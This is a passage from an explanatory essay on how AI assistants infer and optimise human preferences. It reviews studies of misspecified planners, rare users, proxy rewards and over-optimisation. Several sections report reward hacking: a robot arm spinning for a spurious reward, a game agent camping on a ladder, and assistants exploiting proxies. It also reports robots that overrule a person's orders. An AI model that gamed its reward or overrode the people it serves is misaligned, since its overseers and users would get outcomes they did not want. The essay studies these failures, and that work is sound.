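Kang's theorems assume that every user has a clear favourite reply, better than any other by at least a fixed margin. Ruth often has no such favourite, and neither did the coffee drinker with 401 cups. Kang also presents diversity as necessary for learning efficiently from past choices, but it isn't among the assumptions of the theorem about past choices. The clear-favourite assumption may therefore explain much of the efficient learning. Kang's online simulation had ten diverse users and ten dimensions, and regret levelled off early in a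 run of 400,000 interactions. The simulation didn't include a population that lacked diversity, and few real assistants could collect so many choices from ten people.

### Who loses when the model is coarse?

People with unusual tastes lose the most when one model describes everyone. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared users with common and rare preferences in two datasets they adapted for this purpose, Personal-LLM and DSP. In Personal-LLM, the rare group was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the other users. DSP had two common types of user, which made up 25% and 60% of the population, and three rare types, which made up 5% each.

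| Model | Personal-LLM, common | Personal-LLM, rare | DSP, common | DSP, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| GPO (personalised) | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Specialist for rare users | 74.5% | 86.7% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

For rare users in DSP, the common model was right only 31.5% of the time. An assistant would have done better by guessing at random, and better still by choosing the opposite of what the model recommended. The model's overall accuracy of 71.7% hides this because rare users are only 15% of the population (0.85 × 78.8 + 0.15 × 31.5 = 71.7). PAFO raised accuracy for these users by 43 points, but overall accuracy by only 6.4.

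Whether personalising a model helps users with rare preferences depends on how the model represents each user. GPO learns a representation of each user, but on Personal-LLM it predicted rare users' choices much worse than the common model did. Zhao, Ni and colleagues explain that training still minimises the average error over everyone's choices, so the most common preferences influence the model most. P-RLHF, which gives every user a learned code, did far better for rare users in both datasets.

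A specialist model for rare users predicted their choices best, but failed with everyone else. PAFO trains a specialist for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for its own group. The final model uses a person's identity and history, so no one has to specify the person's group. Giving rare users more weight in training was less successful. In DSP, it achieved 72.7% accuracy for rare users but lowered accuracy for common users to 76.4%.

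Accuracy isn't always lower for small groups. Zhang and colleagues measured P-GenRM's accuracy in each of its groups of PRISM users, which had between 18 and 930 comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, but the average across groups was 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% across all comparisons. If P-GenRM had been accurate mainly for the largest groups, the average across groups would have been clearly lower.

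## How much of a person's fallible reasoning must the model include?

An assistant that models Ruth's preferences only from her own choices can still be wrong about her if it mistakes a habit for a taste. If she picks the first dinner on the list after a late shift, and that dinner is fish pie, the assistant could conclude that she likes fish pie or that she was too tired to read on. The first conclusion is about her reward function, and the second is about her planner, which turns what she wants into what she does. The assistant observes only her choice, which depends on both, so its designer must also decide how much detail to include about the planner.

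### From perfect choice to noisy choice

The least detailed model of a person's reasoning assumes that they always choose the best option. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the person departs from this assumption in any way, an algorithm that relies on it is not guaranteed to find a reward function with the same best actions as the person's true one.

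Assuming noisily rational choice makes the inference much more robust to errors in the model, although it adds only one parameter, β. Given unlimited data, the assistant will correctly rank every possible way of behaving even if its designer sets β to the wrong value. It will also identify the best action as long as the person takes it more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If Ruth picks curry on 50% of evenings, fish pie on 30% and pasta on 20%, the assistant will correctly infer that curry is her favourite even if the formula predicts different percentages. But if tiredness makes her pick the first dinner more often than the best one, the assistant may infer the wrong favourite.

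*Human irrationality*, a 2021 study of simulated people, found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the inferred rewards less accurate, and did so far more than the irrational behaviour itself. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and walked to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. Under the assumption of noisy rationality, this choice made sense only if the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one. When the algorithm was given the kind of mistake the person made, the mistakes sometimes made the rewards easier to infer.

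### Giving in to temptation

A designer can build a specific bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how impatient they are. Because the value falls fastest over the first few steps, people may abandon a plan as a temptation gets closer.

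In their example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. The same chain has a branch nearer to her starting point, so she would probably have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along. Suppose *k* = 1, and a doughnut is worth 10 to her on arrival but −8 one step later. The café meal is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later, and the café is two steps further than the shop. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 2 in total and the café meal 8.

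| Steps to the doughnut shop | Discounted value of doughnut | Discounted value of café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.17 |

Alice prefers the café until she is one step from the shop, when she changes her mind. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has similar tastes but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

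Their model uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight together. They tested it on three walks in which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that the model's answer is the natural one.

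A more detailed model of the planner also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people a walk like Alice's without telling them anything about her tastes or beliefs. They were more likely to think that she hadn't known the nearer branch was open, or that she liked the second branch better, than that she had given in to temptation. An assistant would need to see more of her behaviour to decide between these explanations.

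### The cost of paying attention

People also make mistakes because attention is costly. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived noisy choice from this fact. They imagine someone who can learn anything about the options before choosing, but pays a cost λ for each unit of information. Write *P*<sub>i</sub> for how often this person picks option *i* overall, and *P*(*i* | *v*) for how often they pick it when the options have values *v*. The information they use is the average of ln[*P*(*i* | *v*) / *P*<sub>i</sub>], which is zero if their choices don't depend on the values at all. To get the most value after paying for information, they must make *v*<sub>i</sub> − λ ln[*P*(*i* | *v*) / *P*<sub>i</sub>] equal for every option they ever pick. Rearranging gives

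$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{P_i \exp(v_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j P_j \exp(v_j/\lambda)}$$

If the person has no reason to favour any option before looking, the *P*<sub>i</sub> are equal and cancel out, leaving the noisily rational formula with β = 1/λ. People therefore choose more reliably when attention takes them less effort. Otherwise, choices lean towards whichever option is usually best. Suppose λ = 1, fish pie is better than curry by one point on 64% of evenings, and curry is better by one point on the rest. Ruth then picks the pie on about 80% of all evenings. When the curry is better, she picks it only about 40% of the time, so an assistant that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that she preferred the pie on those evenings too.

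Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people also save effort by leaving details out of their mental map of a task. In their model, a map's value is how well the plan it produces works, minus a penalty for each detail it includes. They tested this with mazes, where the model subtracted one point for each step and one for each obstacle on the map, so an obstacle was worth including only if overlooking it would add more than about one step.

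In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model compared all 128 possible maps of each maze, and people were more aware of the obstacles it predicted they would include in their maps. Another 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. Some of these mazes had obstacles that were far from the best path but important for planning it, and the model also predicted what people remembered.

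To test whether people's memories simply reflected what they had looked at or steered around, Ho and colleagues had one control group look at the same patterns without planning a route, and another follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. But the model doesn't explain how people find a good map without first examining every detail.

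Simplified maps matter to an assistant because people can ignore details they care about. Ruth may never check how salty a dinner is because reading labels is too much trouble, even though she would rather eat less salt. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses Ho and colleagues' theory to infer both what people want and what they notice. For instance, a driver who overtakes dangerously may have left a car in the passing lane out of their mental map, so they may still care about safety.

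An assistant can similarly misjudge which options a person was able to consider. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't account for this wrongly infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes a good choice for the worst one available and moves its estimate towards the opposite of what the person wants.

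### Which planners predict best?

Risky choice is the best-studied test of how much detail a planner needs. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between gambles on 9,831 problems. The full dataset contains over a million decisions by 14,711 online workers, according to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to find the best version of each type of theory. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the gamble that most people chose, on problems not used to train it.

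| Theory | What it adds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A curve for how much people value money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A curve for how people perceive probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, blended according to the pair of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern in the two gambles | 84.81% |

The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Models that give each gamble a fixed value and compare the two therefore predict choices less accurately than the best models.

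Which theory predicted best also depended on the amount of data. In datasets the size of earlier experiments, a popular refinement called cumulative prospect theory predicted better than the simpler version in the table, but with more data the simpler version did better. The unconstrained network needed the most data, because it easily fitted noise in small samples. The mixture of theories predicted new problems about as well as the network and needed fewer examples.

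A finer planner brought a modest gain of 3.4 percentage points between the first row and the last. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that a short formula found by computer search reached 82.4% on the same dataset, slightly better than the neural version of prospect theory. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, found that a few simple rules, such as focusing on the most likely payoff or avoiding regret, could organise most people's choices. These choices were more concentrated on such rules than choices generated by standard utility models would be.

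The right rules may differ between people, though. *To each their own theory* tested more than 20 theories on 300 individuals and found that almost every theory was the best fit for someone. A mixture of theories explained the choices of the most people.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a much larger model of human behaviour, made by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For people outside the training data, Centaur gave the actual response a probability of 64% on average (geometric mean), compared with 57% for specialised psychological models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. It also did better than a specialised model when researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option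 to a two-option task.

Critics object that a model can predict choices without reasoning as people do. Centaur's input normally includes a participant's earlier responses, so it might do well partly by continuing the pattern in them. Binz and colleagues addressed this by having Centaur complete a task using only its own earlier responses, and it scored 54.1 on average, close to people's 52.8. But even if Centaur reproduced human behaviour perfectly, it would give an assistant only the probability of each choice, without separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make.

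### Why behaviour can't reveal the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't separate a person's preferences from their reasoning using behaviour alone, without further assumptions. They represent the preferences as a reward function *R* and the reasoning as a planner *p*, a function that takes *R* and returns a policy π. The policy is a rule giving the person's action in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so more data can't help.

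Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is one line: choose a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A simplicity rule seems to be the natural way to exclude such a contrived planner, but three contrived pairs turn out to be very simple:

- **Indifferent:** the reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
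- **Greedy:** the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

There is also a mirror image of every compatible pair. Define the negative of a planner by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

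$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

so someone who competently pursues their goals behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is just as good at defeating themselves.

Suppose Ruth chooses dinner from a list of two options, fish pie and curry, and the pie is always first. She picks the curry when rested and the pie when tired. The natural explanation is that she prefers curry but takes the first dinner on the list when she is tired. The table compares this explanation with Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives.

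| Pair | Planner | Reward when rested (curry, pie) | Reward when tired (curry, pie) | Better dinner when rested | Better dinner when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Best dinner if rested, first on the list if tired | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Curry | Curry |
| Indifferent | Curry if rested, pie if tired, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Either | Either |
| Greedy | Highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Curry | Pie |
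| Anti-greedy | Lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Pie | Curry |
| Natural, negated | Worst dinner if rested, first on the list if tired | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Pie | Pie |

All five pairs predict the same choices, but between them they support every possible recommendation. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the worst mistake would leave Ruth 2 points worse off. An assistant with no idea which pair is right can toss a coin, but Ruth could still lose 1 point on average. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever an observer does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

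Their measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A program can compute Ruth's behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three contrived pairs is only a description of the behaviour plus a few short instructions, such as "reward whatever she does", and is therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The negated pair adds only two minus signs to the natural pair, so it is about as simple as that one.

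These results hold for programming languages that can express the basic steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the natural pair has a one-character name, but that would build in the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair, and requiring the two halves to be similarly complex. They argue that none of these changes solves the problem. For example, an observer could meet the last requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

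They also conjecture that the natural pair is more complex than the contrived ones, because a realistic planner would have to include the exact strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so a description of the planner has to include somebody's judgement as well as the behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish the natural pair from its negative.

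The two usual ways to choose a model therefore can't identify what Ruth wants. All five pairs make identical predictions, so predictive accuracy can't distinguish between them. Counting bits, which helped decide how many groups of diners to model, could even favour a contrived pair. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

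### Adding assumptions about what people want

People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and still hope that a few modest ones will let an assistant infer the rest from data.

In Ruth's case, two assumptions are enough. The first is that tiredness doesn't change how much she likes each dinner, which excludes the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The second is that she picks the dinner she likes more when she is rested, which excludes the indifferent and negated pairs. Only the natural pair is left. However, her choices can't confirm either assumption, and the first could easily be false. If she really wants comfort food after a late shift, the greedy pair is right and the assistant should offer her the pie.

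Other evidence about how a person reasons may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She might want the money and expect to win, or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing and expect to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see that she estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called because her chances were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need assumptions to identify which of her thoughts were about her chances, too.

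### How much harm does a wrong planner do?

Even with good assumptions, no designer will describe Ruth's planner perfectly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how an error in the planner affects the inferred reward function. It first shows that when actions can vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the assumed planner predicts in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still exceed half of its maximum. To construct such a case, however, Hong et al. had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

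Their second result is that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward shrinks as the planner improves:

$$\text{expected squared error in reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in planner}$$

Here the planner's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's actual ones. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Many natural biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

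They also tested the relationship in a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from their flying. As the researchers changed the assumed planner from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of these players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. This result is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number.

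Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allowed for a much wider range of reward functions and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They criticised Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, because two functions can be close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They proved that a tiny error in either the planner's discount factor or the model of how actions lead to outcomes can lead to an error of at least 0.5 on this measure. The discount factor sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

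Suppose, for example, that the assistant assumes Ruth's discount factor is 0.90. It considers a reward function that gives her an extra 900 points for ordering a starter but takes away 1,000 points one step later. At a factor of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900, so the two cancel out and the assistant can't tell from her choices whether her reward function includes them. If her factor is actually 0.91, the loss counts as 910 and ordering a starter leaves her 10 points worse off overall. That is far more than the one-point difference between curry and fish pie, and the extra gains and losses could be even larger.

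Skalse and Abate also proved that very different reward functions can produce very similar behaviour. This matters less when preferences are very weak, because their measure of difference ignores the size of rewards. It treats preferring curry by 0.01 points as the opposite of preferring pie by 0.01 points, though confusing the two would make almost no difference to Ruth.

The two groups' results are compatible, because a coarse reward function leaves less room for error. A reward function with a separate number for every action and outcome can encode a hidden bonus and penalty, which the position of a landing pad can't. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one is still among them. So a designer who wants a finer reward function needs a more accurate planner, or stronger assumptions about it.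 For example, if the model gives curry one value for all evenings, it has to treat Ruth's choice of pie after a late shift as a mistake. With a separate value for each context, the same choice could be a mistake or reflect her tastes, and the designer has to decide which before the assistant can learn anything from it.

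## What goes wrong when an assistant optimises a model that is too coarse or too fine?

Researchers usually test a model of Ruth's preferences on choices much like the ones it learned from. But an assistant that optimises the model looks for whatever scores highest, even if that is a dinner unlike any she has ordered. Researchers call the reward function an assistant optimises a proxy, to distinguish it from what the person values. A proxy's errors can determine what the assistant does even when they are too rare to affect the proxy's test accuracy.

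### Attributes the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a proxy that covers only some of what a person cares about. In the paper's model, the person values *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a proxy that includes only *J* of these attributes (*J* < *L*) and keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

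Their first theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases with every attribute it names. If the robot's changes settle on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on a named attribute.

The paper's example is a service that recommends online content. Its designer cares about four things: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the levels of these four things, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The table shows the levels the robot finally reaches if none can fall below 0 and the proxy is the sum of only the levels it includes.

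| Attributes in the proxy | Final levels | True value |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

A coarse proxy is most dangerous when the attributes it ignores already have high levels. If the four attributes start at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a total value of 18, optimising the two-attribute proxy of revenue and engagement eventually lowers that value by 3.9 points. If they start at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a total value of 12, optimising the same proxy raises it by 2.1.

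Even from (3, 3, 6, 6), the true value rises before it falls. If the robot raises revenue and engagement together and takes equally from diversity and well-being, the true value climbs from 18 to a peak of 20, when all four levels are 5. It then falls, dropping below 18 once revenue and engagement each pass 6.7.

The floor of 0 limits the loss in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Write *U*(*s*) for the true value of a state *s*, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the resource limit. The main condition is that for every number *u*, the set

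$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If the condition holds and an unnamed attribute can fall low enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to *u* or below. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns make the condition more likely to hold, because each further gain in a named attribute is then worth less compared with what the robot gives up for it.

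One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that isn't in the proxy. From (3, 3, 6, 6), it could then raise revenue and engagement only to 3.74 each, for a total of 19.5 across all four attributes. But this requires the robot to recognise and protect attributes that nobody listed.

Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At (3, 3, 6, 6), a small amount of resources adds twice as much value when the robot spends it on revenue or engagement as on either of the other two attributes, so the coarse proxy includes the right attributes at first. It becomes the wrong proxy once all four levels reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with suitably smooth and diminishing returns, the robot approaches the best possible state if the person keeps replacing the proxy with one that consists of the attributes where resources currently add the most and the least value, and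 the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged. A proxy with two attributes at a time can therefore achieve as much as one with all four, but someone must monitor all four to choose which two to include.

### Overruling a sensible order

A missing attribute can also make an assistant distrust good instructions. Suppose three dinners have price and spiciness levels of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and Ruth orders the middle one because the other two contain coriander. The middle dinner can't score higher than both of the others on any weighted sum of price and spiciness. An assistant that knows only those two attributes will conclude that she made a mistake and serve her one of the dinners with coriander.

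Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that received orders from a person who sometimes made mistakes. The robot could obey or take the action that seemed best given what it had inferred about the person's preferences. It had ten possible actions, and the person cared about ten attributes. A robot that knew which attributes the person cared about did better than one that always obeyed, because it learned to ignore mistaken orders.

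Robots whose models of the person's preferences were missing attributes overruled the person too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra attributes obeyed more often than they needed to, but they still did better than if they had always obeyed, and with enough orders to learn from, they did as well as a robot with the correct attributes. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many attributes rather than too few.

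### Attributes that don't matter

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) warned about surplus attributes in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, based on experiments with simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 computer-generated comparisons between two movements, then used reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The table compares robots that optimised the learned reward with robots that optimised the true one.

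| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function scored the failing robot's behaviour above the successful robot's, so the failures came from the reward function rather than the optimisation.

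In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. In the training data, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant attributes step by step, performance improved almost linearly.

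The two studies' results differ because their assumptions differed. Milli and colleagues drew every attribute independently at random, both while the robot was learning and afterwards, and the person's orders followed the formula that the robot assumed. An irrelevant attribute therefore had no lasting correlation with the orders, and its estimated weight shrank towards zero as data accumulated. In Tien and colleagues' data, relevant and irrelevant attributes moved together, and optimisation led the robots into behaviour that the data barely covered.

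A small error in a model can become large when the assistant can choose options unlike those the person has chosen before. Suppose Ruth's favourite dinners happened to come with slightly more side dishes, so the model gives each side dish 0.1 points. Her past dinners had between none and three, so the mistake never changed a score by more than 0.3. It will rarely matter if the assistant chooses from the same menus, but an assistant that can order whatever it likes might add 40 side dishes for 4 extra points.

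Tien and colleagues' results show that a reward model can also be too coarse. When the model for the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant attributes. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger model solved the problem, but adding one attribute, whether the robot had just scratched the itch, greatly improved performance.

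A relevant attribute can mislead too. In the training data for feeding, most spoons approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot sometimes carried the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Removing irrelevant attributes didn't fix this. Varying each attribute separately in the data, over the whole range the assistant can reach, seems to matter most.

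Test accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences, some models that were 99.5% accurate on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and were 98.5% accurate.

### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant may be able to detect a missing attribute from orders it can't explain. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether a reward function fitted to that order alone would recommend the same action. With the right attributes it almost always would, so frequent failures suggest that attributes are missing. In that case, the robot kept obeying. This check improved results when attributes were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

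Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the rationality parameter β to detect when a robot's model can't explain a person's behaviour. They fix the overall size of the person's weights so that the robot can estimate β along with the weights' relative sizes. The estimate of β is high if some set of weights explains what the person did and close to zero if none does, in which case the robot barely changes its beliefs about the person.

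They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot's model had three attributes: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. When participants steered around the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no attribute for, β was low for every set of weights. But from a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that participants were trying to avoid the laptop.

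In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, and the other learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. The second version ended up significantly closer to the intended movement when the push concerned an attribute the robot lacked, and the two did about equally well when the robot had the relevant attribute. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the second version, but didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted.

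The assistant can't tell from a low β which attribute is missing, so it may have to ask. There may also be no missing attribute, since a careless person also produces a low β.

Bobu and colleagues also point out that omissions are harder to detect in a more expressive model, because it can explain almost anything. The coarse model of Ruth's dinners has only three weights, so it would soon fail to explain why she rejects dishes with coriander. The fine model could give each rejected dinner its own low value, and would then fit her choices for a long time without including coriander. An assistant using it would steer her away from the same dinners even when they were made without coriander.

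### Mistaking means for ends

Some errors remain even when the model has every relevant attribute. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

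The main example has three states, which could describe Ruth's dinner parties. An ordinary day is worth 0 points, a day of preparation −1 and a party 20. Each ordinary day, there is a 1% chance that her friends are free and she can start preparing. The party follows the preparation, and then ordinary days resume. Holding parties whenever possible averages about 0.19 points a day.

Suppose the proxy gives a day of preparation 1 point instead of −1, because Ruth is always glad to reach that stage. Holding parties earns 0.21 proxy points a day, while preparing forever earns 1. An assistant that optimises this proxy will keep her preparing and never let the party start. Her true score will then be −1 point a day, the worst possible result in the example, even though the proxy scores ordinary days and parties correctly.

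Ordinary methods of reward learning can produce this error. They usually assume that people compare two sequences of events only by the rewards within each. But people also think about what will happen next, which is why Ruth prefers a preparation day to an ordinary one. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, a standard algorithm with unlimited suitable data learns how promising each state is instead of how rewarding. With the 1% chance above, optimising the result would keep Ruth preparing whenever a party is worth more than about 1.01 points.

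More data can't correct this, because the model of how Ruth chooses is wrong. The remedy is a finer model that separates what she enjoys from the results she expects later. Even then, a small error in separating the two can do severe harm if the final reward is large and rarely available.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an AI system to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The system stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the learned reward gave it points for being there. The risk of this is greatest when the final goal is hard to reach repeatedly and an intermediate step is easy to prolong, so an assistant managing a long project is at greater risk than one ordering a single dinner.

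### How hard should an assistant optimise?

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how the same proxy can help or harm. A chatbot writes one of three replies, and the proxy is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant attribute.

| Reply | How often the chatbot writes it | True quality | Irrelevant attribute | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
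| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common replies correctly, so it would look good in most tests. Suppose the chatbot writes several replies and sends the one with the highest proxy score. Average quality is 0.74 with a single reply and 0.84 when the chatbot chooses from 4, but it falls to 0.76 with 16 and 0.47 with 100, because a larger set is more likely to include reply C.

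A slightly better proxy, with true quality making up 62% of the score instead of 60%, would rank reply A first, and a wider search would only help. But a real chatbot can write far more than three replies, and a wide enough search might find one that scores even higher on the irrelevant attribute. A designer could therefore refine the model, limit the search, or both.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy would need to make unlimited optimisation safe. They consider a very capable AI system that knows its environment and pursues whichever outcome the proxy rates highest. Under their assumptions,

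$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D(v \,\|\, v_0)$$

Here *v* is the lowest acceptable average value, and *v*<sub>0</sub> is roughly the value the system would achieve by optimising a random goal. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *v*<sub>0</sub>, and *p* is the average chance that the system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. A small *p* raises the requirement because the proxy has to identify both a safe outcome and alternatives in case that one proves impossible.

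If *v* = 0.5, *v*<sub>0</sub> = 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, *D* is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Each choice provides at most one bit, so the person would have to make at least 4 million choices.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. People's preferences have more structure than that. If Ruth's tastes follow the middling model, 20 numbers determine the value of all 1,080 dinners, so the assistant can learn about many dinners from one. The result is a reason for caution when preferences have little structure, but it doesn't show that every useful model needs millions of bits.

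Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They weaken the optimisation by penalising the system for departing from its default behaviour. If the penalty is strong enough, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit does better than the best uninformed behaviour. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising default behaviours can turn out better than others. Even a very coarse model can therefore be useful if the assistant doesn't optimise it too strongly. But the theorem doesn't specify which proxy to use or how strong the penalty should be.

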